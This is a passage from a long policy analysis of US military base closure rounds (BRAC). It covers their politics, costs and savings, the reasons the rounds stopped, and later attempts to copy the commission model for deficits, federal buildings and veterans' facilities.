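The end of the Cold War came too late to explain the first round, since Congress passed the 1988 Act a year before the Berlin Wall fell. A shrinking military also does not reliably make Congress more willing to close bases. Twight traces the 1977 restrictions partly to anger over the closures that followed the Vietnam War. The collapse of the Soviet Union surely made the lists of 1991 to 1995 longer and easier to defend, but Congress had accepted the method before then.

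Deficits were already at a record in 1985, when Congress tried to repair the closure law, yet the attempt to close Mather two years later still failed. Prior agreement can't fully explain the closures either, because members had agreed for years that there were surplus bases while blocking individual closures. But deficits and prior agreement were probably both necessary for Congress to create the commissions. If members had seen no surplus bases, or had not needed the money, they would have had little reason to give up their power over bases.

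Good timing did not guarantee closures either. Brown released his 1979 list twenty months before the next election, and it produced no major closure. But McNamara named 63 bases in April 1964, about seven months before a presidential election, and closed them despite the protests.

Of the factors in the table, only Congress's power to save a single base matches the results. Closures went ahead when members lacked that power and stopped when they had it, regardless of the deficit or the calendar. Blame shifting therefore explains less than many accounts suggest. The rules are enough to explain why bases closed once the BRAC laws were in force. Blame matters mainly in explaining why, in 1988 and again in 1990, members gave up the power to stop closures.

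Cheney's 1990 and 1991 closure lists are the closest of several comparisons that could show how much shifting blame mattered, because the secretary, the deficit and the state of the Cold War were nearly the same. Congress responded to the first list by requiring a commission, and let the second take effect after a commission had revised it. But the first list also looked partisan and came out in an election year, so members may have wanted fairness more than protection from blame.

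A better test would compare elections after the Pentagon's closures of the 1960s with elections after BRAC closures of similar size. If incumbents lost votes in the 1960s but not under BRAC, that would favor blame shifting. If they lost votes in neither period, closures rarely did the electoral harm that members feared. Researchers could also tell different groups of voters about the same closure, attributing it to a vote of Congress, to the Pentagon or to a commission, and ask each group whether it would reelect a representative who had opposed the closure. On present evidence, blame shifting probably helped win votes for the BRAC laws, but the desire to save money and to keep the choice away from the Pentagon may have been enough without it.

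### Did Congress escape its responsibility?

If shifting blame worked, it created a problem for democracy. David Schoenbrod, a law professor, argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that Congress should itself make the hard choices in its laws. When it delegates them, he argued, members can take credit for a popular goal while unelected officials take the blame for the burdens, and voters cannot tell whom to vote out. Mayer writes that Schoenbrod criticized BRAC only mildly, noting that it let Congress shift the blame for unpopular decisions.

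Mayer liked the results of BRAC but worried about the process. Congress normally keeps some control over the agencies it delegates to by requiring them to publish proposed rules and take comments, letting courts review their decisions, and retaining the power to change their budgets every year. But it exempted the BRAC commissions from the general law on agency procedure, limited court review and, after the first round, provided money for closures in advance. Mayer thought that a largely unaccountable body had made binding decisions without local representation, and that Congress was right to be reluctant to repeat this on broader questions.

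Defenders of BRAC can reply that Congress made the main choice. Members voted on the record to close surplus bases, set up the process and put limits on the commissioners. They then had a chance to reject each list. A voter who disliked the policy could hold her representative responsible for supporting it, even if he had not picked the base.

That reply is partly right, but it overstates the evidence. The House vote on Armey's bill in 1988 was clear enough, but Congress passed the 1990 Act as part of that year's defense authorization bill, which members could support for many other reasons. Congress also let the defense secretary's 1991 criteria stand rather than writing its own. The Senate held a final vote on only one of the five lists, so most senators never had to take a recorded position on the others.

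But the older system also provided little accountability. Between 1977 and 1988, members kept bases open through committee requests, obscure clauses and private calls to the Pentagon, and no one had to vote for the waste that resulted. A taxpayer who wanted surplus bases closed could look up how her representative had voted on the 1995 list, but ten years earlier she would have had no way of knowing that he had called Lawrence Korb at the Pentagon to keep a base open.

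## What the closures achieved and why the rounds stopped

Whether BRAC succeeded depends on the measure. The closure lists took effect, and the rounds of 1988 to 1995 almost certainly saved money. The 2005 round is harder to defend. Nobody has properly checked whether the commissions chose the right bases, and since 2005 Congress has refused every request for another round.

### How many bases closed

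Before BRAC, the country had gone a decade without closing a major base. Reilly and Coyne (2025), in *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*, count 121 major closures over the five rounds, while *Reconceiving Military Base Redevelopment* (2016) reports 128 closed domestic bases. Maher, in *Smart Redevelopment is Returning Former Military Bases to Economic Engines*, counts more than 350 installations, which must include minor sites, many of them reserve centers of a few acres. The total of 424 also covers bases that lost units but stayed open.

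The Congressional Research Service reports that the rounds cut the Pentagon's infrastructure by an average of 5 percent each, measured by what it would cost to rebuild the facilities. Five cuts of that size come to nearly a quarter. How much the 2005 round cut is uncertain. Government Executive's *BRAC Savings Estimates Were Flawed, Report Says* (2013) reports that GAO counted 24 major closures in that round but found that the Pentagon had no documents showing how much infrastructure it had shed.

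### What the closures cost and saved

The Pentagon says the five rounds together save it $12 billion a year. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022). The last column divides each round's cost to date by the yearly savings the Pentagon reports for it, ignoring inflation and interest.

| Round | Commission's cost estimate | Spent by September 2020 | Claimed savings per year | Years of savings needed to cover the cost |
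|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 1991 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1993 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1995 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2005 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| All rounds | 43.0 | 64.5 | 12.0 | 5.4 |

The total spent includes $0.4 billion that the department could not assign to a round.

Environmental cleanup explains the overrun in the first four rounds. The department spent $28.2 billion on those rounds, $6.2 billion more than estimated, but the estimates left out environmental work, which cost $12.7 billion. The department would have had to spend much of this money anyway, since it must also clean up contaminated land on bases that stay open. Closing a base probably forced it to do the work sooner, and sometimes to a higher standard so that civilians could use the land.

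The savings are less certain than the costs. The Pentagon has repeated the $12 billion figure since at least 2010 without updating it. It estimated each round's savings after completing that round (in 1999 for the 1993 list) by counting expenses it no longer had to pay, such as utility bills and maintenance contracts. Since then, its spending on personnel and on running bases has risen and fallen for reasons other than inflation, so GAO considers the old estimates unlikely to remain valid. Officials told GAO they lacked complete records of the calculations and could not justify the cost of redoing them. In July 2005, GAO urged Rumsfeld to track and update the savings from the coming round, and the Pentagon agreed, according to Government Executive's *Review questions Pentagon’s base closure cost savings estimates* (2005).

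An outdated estimate is not necessarily too high, and before the 2005 round GAO called the net savings "substantial but imprecise". The case for the first four rounds does not depend on an exact figure. In 1999 the department expected them to save $6 billion a year after 2001, and it now claims $7.9 billion. Even at $4 billion a year, the savings would have covered the $28.2 billion cost in about seven years.

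### Why the 2005 round cost so much

The first four rounds took place in or just after the last years of the Cold War, mostly while the military was shrinking. During the 2005 round, the country was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, its forces were stable or growing, and the Pentagon planned to bring 70,000 service members and relatives home from Europe and Asia. Rumsfeld's main goal was to reorganize the military for new kinds of war, a process he called transformation, and some of his proposals would never have paid for themselves.

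The Pentagon forecast that the 2005 round would save $49 billion over 20 years. The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission's *Final Report* (2005) called this "vastly overestimated", mainly because the Pentagon had counted as savings the pay of 26,830 service members whom it planned to move to other posts and keep paying. At Pope Air Force Base in North Carolina, personnel reductions made up 97.8 percent of the claimed savings. In 2007 GAO found that $1.85 billion of the roughly $4 billion in expected annual savings was pay of this kind.

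The Pentagon disagreed with GAO, and its position has some merit. If closing a base frees 100 soldiers for posts that the Army would otherwise have hired people to fill, the Army avoids paying 100 more people. But the Pentagon would need to show that it would have hired them. Even then, the closure would not free money for other uses or reduce the defense budget, as some taxpayers might have expected it to.

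Costs rose as the expected savings fell. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) puts the one-time cost of the round at $35.1 billion, up from the commission's estimate of $21 billion, a 53 percent increase after adjusting for inflation. Construction cost $24.5 billion, compared with less than $7 billion for all four earlier rounds combined. The Pentagon had told the commission that existing buildings could house the incoming units, but later decided that many could not.

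Congress was responsible for some of the increase. In 2008 it called for "world-class" facilities at the new Walter Reed medical center, and the cost of that project, which included a hospital in Virginia, rose from $989 million to $2.7 billion. But the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* quotes Lucian Niemeyer, an assistant secretary of defense under President Trump, who later acknowledged that the department had deliberately used the round "as a recapitalization tool", meaning a way to replace old buildings. Niemeyer added that the BRAC law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the costs. Once the list became binding, the commission no longer controlled it, and the Pentagon could enlarge the projects on it.

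GAO judged the round by its net present value, which is discounted savings minus discounted costs over 20 years. By 2012 its estimate had fallen from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Both figures include the disputed military pay, which the commission's estimates imply was worth about $20 billion. Excluding that pay, the round probably lost about $10 billion over the 20 years to 2025. Even with the pay included, GAO expected 75 of the 182 recommendations to cost more than they saved, compared with 30 when the commission approved them.

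Rumsfeld's reorganization of the military may have been worth the money, but the department has little evidence that it was. The commission found that very few of his proposals would make the services work more closely together. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) reports that the services and defense agencies generally did not measure whether the round had met its goals.

### Whether the commissions chose the right bases

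The later lists showed no partisan bias, but that does not prove the choices were sound. Planners compared options with a computer model called COBRA (Cost of Base Realignment Actions). GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) describes the model as a reasonable way to compare options, although the Pentagon often entered requirements that were too low.

The errors in the 2005 cost estimates were uneven, so the Pentagon may have preferred some closures that were worse than the alternatives. Understating every cost by the same proportion would not have changed how the options ranked. But the cost of closing Brooks City-Base in Texas nearly doubled, from $325 million to $608 million, while the cost of closing Fort McPherson in Georgia nearly quadrupled, from $215 million to $805 million. Fort McPherson's expected savings were large enough that closing it may still have been right.

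At least one decision did not last. The 1995 round mothballed most of Fort Greely in Alaska and moved the headquarters of an Arctic test center to Fort Wainwright, about 100 miles from the center's test range. In 2001 Congress in effect reopened Fort Greely by allowing the military to use it for missile defense, which the 1995 commissioners could hardly have foreseen. The 2005 commission then sent the headquarters back, partly to spare its staff a 200-mile round trip in extreme cold, a problem that was foreseeable in 1995.

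Mistakes of this kind are one reason to keep some spare capacity. In 2005 the commission hesitated to close maintenance depots during a war, because the military might need to repair far more vehicles and aircraft than usual. Keeping an unneeded depot open wastes money every year, but replacing a closed one in an emergency could take years. The Pentagon's savings estimates leave out the value of spare capacity, so they can make a closure look better than it is.

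### Towns, land and cleanup

Research from the 1990s found that towns were usually better off in the long run after a base closed, according to Mayer's Cato Institute article. The results varied widely. *Reconceiving Military Base Redevelopment* links what communities built on former bases to federal funding, contamination and the economic output of the surrounding county. A town with a strong economy and clean land could do well after a closure, but it might also have done well if the base had stayed. Taxpayers for Common Sense says that transferring an Army ammunition plant in Mississippi to NASA after the 2005 round strengthened the local economy. In New Orleans, slow transfers of Navy property left decaying buildings and blight, according to *Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)*, a case study of the base there.

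Lobbying also continued after a base closed. According to the blog Conversable Economist, which draws on Reilly and Coyne, the government usually does not auction the land to the highest bidder. It often transfers the property to local authorities cheaply or free, for uses that promise jobs or a public benefit, and interest groups lobby over those uses. For instance, California built a new state university campus on part of Fort Ord, although earlier reports had found that its existing campuses had enough room for the students it expected. Reilly and Coyne suggest auctioning the land instead.

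In 2017 the Pentagon still had more than 70,000 acres to transfer, about 19 percent of the land on closed bases. Politics does not explain all of that delay. About a third of the acreage was at Fort Ord and the Pueblo depot in Colorado, both seriously contaminated, and an auction would not have made that land safe to use. By 2023 the Pentagon had transferred all the land at about 90 percent of the bases on the five lists, leaving 42 bases with some land still to transfer.

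The department expects the cleanup of BRAC land to continue for decades. By September 2020 it had finished with 7,334 of the 8,820 contaminated sites it had identified there. It expects to monitor 889 of the remaining 1,486 indefinitely, and to complete the last cleanup from the 1993 round in 2084. The estimated cost of the remaining work rose from $4.2 billion in fiscal year 2015 to $7 billion in fiscal year 2020, after adjusting for inflation. One reason is PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals that regulators have begun to treat as more dangerous. By March 2021 the department had identified 115 BRAC locations to investigate for them.

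Cleanup of closed bases benefits particular districts, just as open bases do, and Congress has provided more money for it than the Pentagon requested. From fiscal year 2018 to fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon asked for $2.06 billion for BRAC work, nearly all of it on bases that had already closed, and Congress provided $3.12 billion.

### Kelly, McClellan and the loss of trust

Congress's first refusals to hold another round grew out of a dispute over Kelly and McClellan, the two Air Force depots that the commission voted to close in June 1995 against the Pentagon's wishes. Their work was to go to the three remaining depots, in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia. The 23,000 jobs at stake were in Texas and California, two states that mattered in the 1996 presidential election.

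White House officials hinted that President Clinton might reject the whole list to save the two bases, and congressional leaders warned him against it. In early July the Defense Department proposed an alternative it called privatization in place. The bases would officially close, but private contractors would take over the depots and keep most of the jobs there. The Air Force had done something similar in Ohio after the 1993 round, when it hired a contractor to continue the work of a repair center that the commission had voted to close. Clinton approved the list on July 13 and cautioned Congress not to interfere with the plan.

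The plan technically complied with the commission's list but defeated much of its purpose. The commission had wanted three depots to do the work of five, and if contractors kept the other two running, the remaining three would still have too little work. But the commission had no say in how the administration carried out the list.

Republican Representative Floyd Spence complained that "presidential politics were paramount" in Clinton's decision. The House still let the list stand by a wide margin. Members who objected to the plan had no reason to reject the list, because rejecting it would have kept both depots open.

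In 1997, House members who wanted to protect their own depots added a clause to the defense budget that barred contractors from doing the work at Kelly and McClellan while the other three depots were below 80 percent of capacity. All three were below that level, so the clause would have killed the plan to use contractors at the two sites. Clinton threatened a veto, and Congress settled for letting contractors and government depots compete for the work. Some of the plan's opponents were conservatives, who had to argue that the government could repair aircraft more efficiently than private companies.

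In April 1998 someone leaked a memo by F. Whitten Peters, the acting secretary of the Air Force. It described unusually strong White House interest in getting the defense company Lockheed Martin to bid for McClellan's work and do it in California. Lockheed Martin bid but lost to a team of the Utah depot and Boeing. Representative Norm Sisisky told Peters that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of another round.

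Congress turned down the Pentagon's requests for more rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999. Mayer attributes much of this to bitterness over the depots. He also notes that the federal budget was moving into surplus, which made savings less urgent, and that Defense Secretary William Cohen said "all of the easy choices" had already been made. He adds that some members may have used the scandal as an excuse to protect their own bases.

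Congress authorized the 2005 round in 2001, the year Clinton left office. There were no more easy closures to make than before, so the timing suggests that distrust of his administration had helped stop the rounds. But Republicans, who controlled the House throughout, also had partisan reasons to trust George W. Bush with a new round.

### The refusals after 2005

The 2005 commission wanted the process to continue. It drafted a law that would have allowed another round in 2014 and 2015, according to Lockwood, but Congress did not adopt it. The law would also have kept part of the commission running to report each year on spending, cleanup and any privatization in place. That would have addressed the main weakness of the 1995 and 2005 rounds, which was that nobody independent supervised what the executive branch did with a binding list.

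The Pentagon asked for a new round in every budget from fiscal year 2013 to fiscal year 2018. It promised that the next round would resemble those of 1993 and 1995 and save about $2 billion a year, and it offered to limit recommendations that would not pay for themselves within 20 years. Congress refused every time and put bans in its annual defense laws. The spending law for fiscal year 2019 forbade the Pentagon to use its money even to "propose, plan for, or execute" another round, much as Congress had once barred it from studying the closure of Mather.

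The cost of the 2005 round was a large part of the reason the rounds stopped, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC's Long, Hard Slog* also concludes. Members of Congress had accepted local losses in return for national savings, and the most recent round had saved far less than they expected.

The Pentagon also had trouble proving that it still had too many bases. In 2016 and 2017 it put its excess capacity at 22 or 19 percent, depending on which year's forces it used. Both estimates measured how the ratio of bases to forces had changed since 1989, not whether particular buildings stood empty. GAO found in 2018 that the analysis was not accurate enough to give Congress a reasonable estimate.

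A Pentagon report in 2020 dropped the overall percentages and explained why they could be misleading. Suppose a base has 14 battalion headquarters, each with 20 percent more space than it needs. By total space, the base could hold 16.8 headquarters, but no single building has room for another battalion. The report found some excess in the Army and Air Force, while the Navy and Marine Corps largely had too little space.

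The Pentagon's most recent briefing to Congress on the subject, in January 2025, again gave no overall percentage. The active-duty Army reported about two million square feet each of excess space and shortages. Scattered excess like this strengthens the case for demolishing or sharing buildings rather than closing whole bases. Another round could bring the scattered units together, but the 2005 round showed that this can require a lot of new construction.

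The Pentagon has not asked for a round since 2017. It has tried to improve its property records, demolish unneeded buildings and consolidate units within its ordinary construction budget. Congress has made it harder to realign bases outside BRAC. Since 2011 the Pentagon has had to give Congress additional reports before a realignment that would remove more than 1,000 service members from a base.

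In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress created one new way to close bases. A governor can ask the Pentagon to close or realign a base in the state if the local governments support the request and there is a plan for reusing the land. The Pentagon must certify that the savings will exceed the costs within five years, then wait 90 days. The total cost of all such closures cannot exceed $2 billion, and the power expires at the end of fiscal year 2029. By April 2019 no state had applied, and the Pentagon said it did not intend to use the law. The lack of applications is unsurprising, since the law depends on the consent of the places that lose most from a closure.

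In August 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for broad authority to sell its property directly. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* that the department could largely bypass the agency that normally handles federal real estate. The department could sell facilities it still needed and lease them back for up to 50 years, and it could spend the proceeds of sales on barracks, weapons and the Golden Dome missile defense system. It would have to give the defense committees only 14 days' notice of a sale, and the authority would last five years.

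Selling a building and leasing it back raises cash without moving anyone, so the proposal would not necessarily reduce the number of bases. It could raise costs in the long run, because the department would pay rent on property it now owns. The Pentagon is also planning to add a base. On October 1, 2026, Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’* reported a competition among states for what would be the first domestic installation built since the 1980s.

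## Where copies of the model succeeded and failed

Congress has not used BRAC since 2005, but its members have often proposed a similar process for other decisions they find hard. In his Cato Institute article, Mayer lists proposals from the early 1990s for commissions on defense policy, entitlements, campaign finance, Medicare, farm extension offices, Amtrak stations, civilian agency buildings and business subsidies. None had produced significant results by 1999. A 2018 law on veterans' hospitals and clinics is the only later law borrowing from BRAC that combined the default, the package rule and the independent commission.

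### Five conditions

The history of the closures suggests that the design needs five conditions:

1. Members agree on the goal and disagree only about who should bear the losses.
2. The items on the list are of one kind, so a commission can compare them by the same criteria.
3. Each list hurts only a minority of members.
4. Members trust the authors of the list to be reasonably impartial.
5. Congress is willing to give up its power to change individual decisions later.

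Mayer proposed versions of most of these. The third follows from the vote arithmetic of an all-or-nothing list.

Mayer also argued, following the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, that Congress gives an outside body less power when its subject is broader. A member could estimate the worst that a base-closing commission might do to her district. A commission on the whole budget could close her base, cut farm payments and raise taxes, so she has more reason to keep the final decision. Budget choices are also harder to compare. A commission can work out which of two Air Force bases is less cost-effective, but it has no similar test for whether mass-transit subsidies deserve money more than college aid or a military pay raise.

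Congress kept final say over the broad commissions of the 1990s, since proposals from the commission on entitlements and taxes and the one on Medicare had to pass as ordinary laws. The Senate voted 63 to 36 to set aside even a nonbinding resolution endorsing the entitlement commission's main ideas. Congress later abolished a Medicare payment board, created in 2010, whose cost cuts would have taken effect unless Congress intervened. The board never had any members.

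The apparent success of the 1981 Social Security commission led by Alan Greenspan does not show that Congress would let a broad plan take effect by default, because Congress had to pass the 1983 reforms itself. Conversable Economist credits the commission with the changes behind the 1983 law, which kept the system solvent until the early 2030s, and suggests trying another commission. Mayer replies that the commission ended in deadlock, and that White House officials, congressional leaders and a few commissioners worked out the reforms in separate talks.

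### What each copy borrowed

| Attempt | Default | Package | Independent author | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman, 1985 | Automatic cuts if the forecast deficit exceeded a target | Broadly uniform cuts to the programs covered | None; a formula set the cuts | Congress raised the targets in 1987 and replaced them in 1990 |
| Simpson-Bowles commission, 2010 | None | None in law | Partly; 12 of its 18 members sat in Congress | Eleven members backed its plan, and it needed 14 |
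| Deficit supercommittee, 2011 | None for its plan; automatic cuts if it failed | Yes | No; all 12 members sat in Congress | It did not agree on a plan |
| Public Buildings Reform Board, 2016 | Sales go ahead once the White House budget office approves | The budget office accepts or rejects the list | Yes | The Biden administration declined its list, and later sales have been slow |
| Veterans' facilities commission, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the department could lend most of its staff | The Senate confirmed no commissioners |

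### Commissions on the deficit and on regulation

In January 2010 the Senate considered a bill to create a deficit commission whose plan Congress would have voted on quickly and without amendments. The bill failed because it received 53 votes and needed 60, and several Republicans who had cosponsored it voted against it. President Obama then created a commission by executive order, led by Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator, and Erskine Bowles, a former chief of staff to President Clinton. An executive order cannot bind Congress, so the commission's plan would not take effect by default, and Congress was not legally required to vote on it. In December 2010, 11 of the 18 members supported a plan to reduce deficits by about $4 trillion over a decade through tax increases and spending cuts. The House rejected a budget modeled on it in March 2012, by 382 to 38.

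The supercommittee had more power. In August 2011 Congress told six Democrats and six Republicans from the two houses to find $1.5 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If seven members had approved a plan, both houses would have had to vote on it within weeks, without amendments. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, half of them in defense. Supporters hoped the threat of these cuts would force a compromise, but in November 2011 the committee's leaders announced that the members had not reached one.

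Under BRAC, the commission's carefully chosen closures took effect if Congress did nothing. The 2011 supercommittee's plan, however, needed majorities in both houses and the president's signature, and inaction led to automatic cuts that almost no one had wanted. Either party could block a plan if it preferred those cuts to the other party's terms.

Later bills have also left the decision with Congress. In January 2024 the House Budget Committee voted 22 to 12 for a bill to create a fiscal commission of 12 members of Congress and four nonvoting outside experts. The commission's plan would have taken effect only if both houses passed it without amendments. The bill died at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full House.

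The SCRUB Act would have set up a nine-member commission to find regulations to repeal, aiming to cut the total cost of regulation by 15 percent. Agencies would have had to repeal the listed regulations only if Congress approved the list. The House passed the bill in January 2016 and again in March 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The two parties disagree about which regulations do more harm than good, so the commission would have lacked the kind of agreement that existed about surplus bases. Since 2025, officials have also tried using AI to pick regulations for repeal, without a commission.

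### Selling federal buildings

Closing empty offices is much closer to closing bases. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Assets Sale and Transfer Act of 2016* explains, agencies propose property to dispose of, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord, revises the list with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A new Public Buildings Reform Board then vets the list, and OMB approves or disapproves it. Congress has no vote on the list. *The Federal Assets Sale and Transfer Act* (Hatch 2022) describes the law as a six-year pilot with three rounds.

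The case for selling seems strong, since the board estimated from cellphone data that only 12 percent of federal headquarters space in Washington was occupied in the first nine months of 2023 (The Washington Times, 2026). But FEDweek reports that officials told GAO of "numerous setbacks" in the first two rounds, and the Biden administration declined to adopt the board's recommendations, according to another Washington Times article (2026). The default did not begin until the budget office approved a list, so one administration could stop the sales by withholding approval.

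In May 2025 the Trump administration approved 11 properties for sale. The board estimated that the buildings cost $205 million a year and need $4.3 billion in overdue maintenance (Washington Times, 2025). By March 2026 only one of the 11 had gone to market. A budget office spokesman said the board should focus on selling the other ten "instead of creating another list". But the board only recommends properties, and the GSA has to sell them.

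Funding was another obstacle. The law's designers wanted the proceeds of early sales to pay the initial costs of later ones, such as moving the people who still worked in a building. But for three years in a row, Congress appropriated nothing from the fund that held the proceeds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FASTA Fund Congress Wouldn't Pay For* (2026), a blog post about a September 2026 GAO report. The title of that report, *Federal Real Property*, also lists funding among the challenges that hindered progress. BRAC avoided much of this problem by using a single closure account.

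The Public Buildings Reform Board is due to expire at the end of December 2026, when its last list is also due. In June it asked for comments on 34 properties, according to its *For the Press* (2026).

### The veterans' commission that never met

When Congress decided to copy BRAC for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), more than half of the department's buildings were over 50 years old, nearly 400 were vacant, and repairs would have cost more than $19 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Affairs Asset and Infrastructure Review Act*.

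In the early 2000s, the Department of Veterans Affairs had already tried a commission whose recommendations Congress did not have to accept or reject as a package, in a review called CARES. Anthony Principi, who was then the secretary and later chaired the 2005 base-closure commission, told Congress in 2017 that some of the proposed new hospitals and clinics went ahead, but most of the proposals to close or change existing facilities failed. He blamed the lack of a package rule. His account is brief and does not rule out other causes, but it matches what BRAC's designers feared would happen if members of Congress could pick items from a list.

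The *VA MISSION Act of 2018* followed BRAC closely. The secretary's list would go through the same steps, from a nine-member commission to the president and then to Congress for 45 days. The process would end if the president had not approved the commission's list by March 30, 2023. The commission was less independent than BRAC's because the department could lend it up to two-thirds of the commission's staff, compared with one-third under the 1990 Act. The House passed the law by 347 to 70 and the Senate by 92 to 5, according to Concerned Veterans for America's *CVA on senators canceling AIR Commission*.

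The nominations then fell behind schedule. President Biden was supposed to nominate commissioners by May 31, 2021, eight months before the department's list was due. If he had met the deadline, senators could have confirmed them before learning which hospitals might close. But he had nominated no one by mid-December. The department published its list in March 2022, and Senate Republicans did not propose anyone for the ninth seat until June.

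By then senators knew what their states might lose. Government Executive's *Senators Spike a Plan to Close Hundreds of VA Facilities* (2022) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs proposed closing more than 30 medical centers and 172 outpatient clinics, about a fifth of its clinic total. It also proposed new hospitals, more specialty clinics and greater use of private providers. The main employees' union estimated that the plan would eliminate or relocate more than 50,000 jobs. The department replied that it would end up with more staff overall.

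On June 27, 2022, a bipartisan group of senators (ten according to Government Executive, a dozen according to Federal News Network) announced that they would not let the nominations to the Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission proceed. The group included Jon Tester of Montana, who chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee. Jerry Moran of Kansas, the committee's senior Republican, objected that it would not even hold a confirmation hearing, according to the committee's *Sen. Moran, Rep. Bost's Statements on Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission Process*.

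If the commission had produced a list and the president had approved it, opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of both houses to stop it. Instead, about a dozen senators were able to end the process without a vote, because one of them controlled the committee that had to consider the nominees. The default in the list's favor applied only once the list was finished, and there were no commissioners to write it.

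A House vote that July suggests how much this mattered. Members voted 238 to 191, with 43 Republicans in favor, for an amendment to take away the commission's $5 million. Overriding a veto would have taken 286 votes at that turnout, so a list the president supported could have survived the same opposition. The comparison is rough because the amendment gave the money to a program for homeless veterans and the commission already seemed to have failed. OpenOMB's *Asset Infrastructure Review Commission* records that Congress formally canceled the $5 million in its spending law for 2023.

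BRAC had the same weakness. In early 2005 Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi held up the confirmation of that year's commissioners, and President George W. Bush appointed them during a Senate recess. Biden would have found that much harder, because the Supreme Court narrowed the recess appointment power in 2014 and the Senate now holds brief sessions during most of its breaks. Congress could remove the weakness by letting its leaders appoint commissioners directly, or reduce it by forbidding the department to publish a list until the Senate has confirmed the commissioners. The 1988 commission avoided the problem because Carlucci appointed its members without Senate confirmation.

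The veterans' process failed partly because of the confirmation rule, but it also fell short on several of the five conditions. Members agreed that the department needed better buildings but disagreed about how much care private providers should deliver. The department had based its list on market research that began in 2019, and its secretary, Denis McDonough, acknowledged that the research did not reflect changes since the pandemic. Large veterans' organizations had supported the 2018 law but testified repeatedly about their concerns with that research, according to the VFW's *Veterans Organizations Comment on Halt to VA's Asset and Infrastructure Review Process*. Closing a hospital could also force patients to travel much farther for care, while closing a base mainly threatened local jobs and business.

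Congress has since considered weaker substitutes. Tester proposed a bill that would have required the department to write a plan for its buildings, according to *After Scuttling VA Overhaul, Senator Rolls Out His Plan to Upgrade Facilities* (2022). In December 2025 the Senate passed a bill, listed in Congress Docket's *VetPAC Act of 2025* (2025), for a new commission on veterans' health care that could only report to Congress and make recommendations.

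### How Congress rewrote Gramm-Rudman

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman, did take effect. It set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than a small margin, the president had to order automatic cuts, half in defense and half in other programs. The law exempted Social Security and several programs for the poor.

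The Gramm-Rudman cuts, like those of 2011, were a threat meant to make Congress agree on a better budget. The columnist George Will objected that equal cuts would treat Amtrak subsidies and programs for babies with spina bifida as having the same social value. BRAC commissioners could protect a valuable base and close a poor one, but the Gramm-Rudman formula cut the programs it covered regardless of their value.

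The first automatic cuts, in March 1986, came to $11.7 billion. That July the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general, the head of GAO, could not decide the size of the cuts, because Congress had the power to remove him. In 1987 Congress passed a law that gave the job to the White House budget office and raised the deficit targets. The table gives the targets and deficits in billions of dollars.

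| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The new targets allowed $228 billion more borrowing from 1988 to 1991 than the old ones, but the government still missed them every year. The automatic cuts depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, so an optimistic forecast could prevent them even if the deficit turned out much larger. By 1990, meeting the next target would have required enormous cuts. Congress replaced the fixed targets with limits on annual spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits had to be paid for. Mayer adds that Congress also left some programs out of its deficit calculations, and that in 1999 members were struggling in the same way against spending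 limits they had adopted two years earlier.

Congress had the same legal power to repeal the BRAC laws but never used it to save bases on a closure list. One reason is that a closure list isolated the members who were losing bases, while Gramm-Rudman threatened programs in every district, so nearly every member had something to gain by loosening it.

The timing also made Gramm-Rudman easier to change. Congress had only 45 days to reject a closure list, and once the department had moved a base's units and sold its land, reversing the decision was expensive. The deficit targets applied to several future years, so Congress could relax each one before it caused any cuts. Members could also attach the change to a bill that had to pass, as they did in 1987, when they raised the targets in a bill to increase the debt limit. Without that increase, the government would soon have been unable to pay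 everything it owed.

### What would count against the conditions

The five conditions may simply describe base closures, the one clear success. If so, anyone could explain a later failure by finding a condition it did not meet. The fifth condition, Congress's willingness to give up control, is especially open to this objection because it is close to the result the conditions are supposed to explain. A fair test would judge that willingness in advance, for instance by whether a law funds a list's recommendations and puts them into effect unless Congress rejects them.

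Some of the conditions would be shown to be unnecessary if a broad plan on a disputed subject took effect by default and Congress then left it alone. Part of the 2011 law comes close. Congress delayed the automatic cuts by two months and later relaxed the limits on annual spending four times. But the cuts to Medicare payments and some other benefits have continued, and the Office of Management and Budget published the order for fiscal year 2027 in April 2026. These cuts cover many kinds of programs, and no trusted commission chose them. However, they are small, since the law limits the Medicare cut to 2 percent, and Congress has extended them several times to offset the cost of other laws. The conditions may therefore matter mainly when losses are large and fall on particular places.

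A copy that met all five conditions and still failed would show that they are not enough. The Public Buildings Reform Board comes closest, since its subject is narrow and few districts depend on a half-empty office in Washington. Its slow progress suggests a sixth condition, that someone with enough money must be obliged to carry out the list. Mayer's argument cannot explain why Congress did not adopt the early 1990s proposals to let a commission decide on closing Amtrak stations or farm extension offices, since that task is no broader than closing bases. The savings may have been too small to justify the effort.

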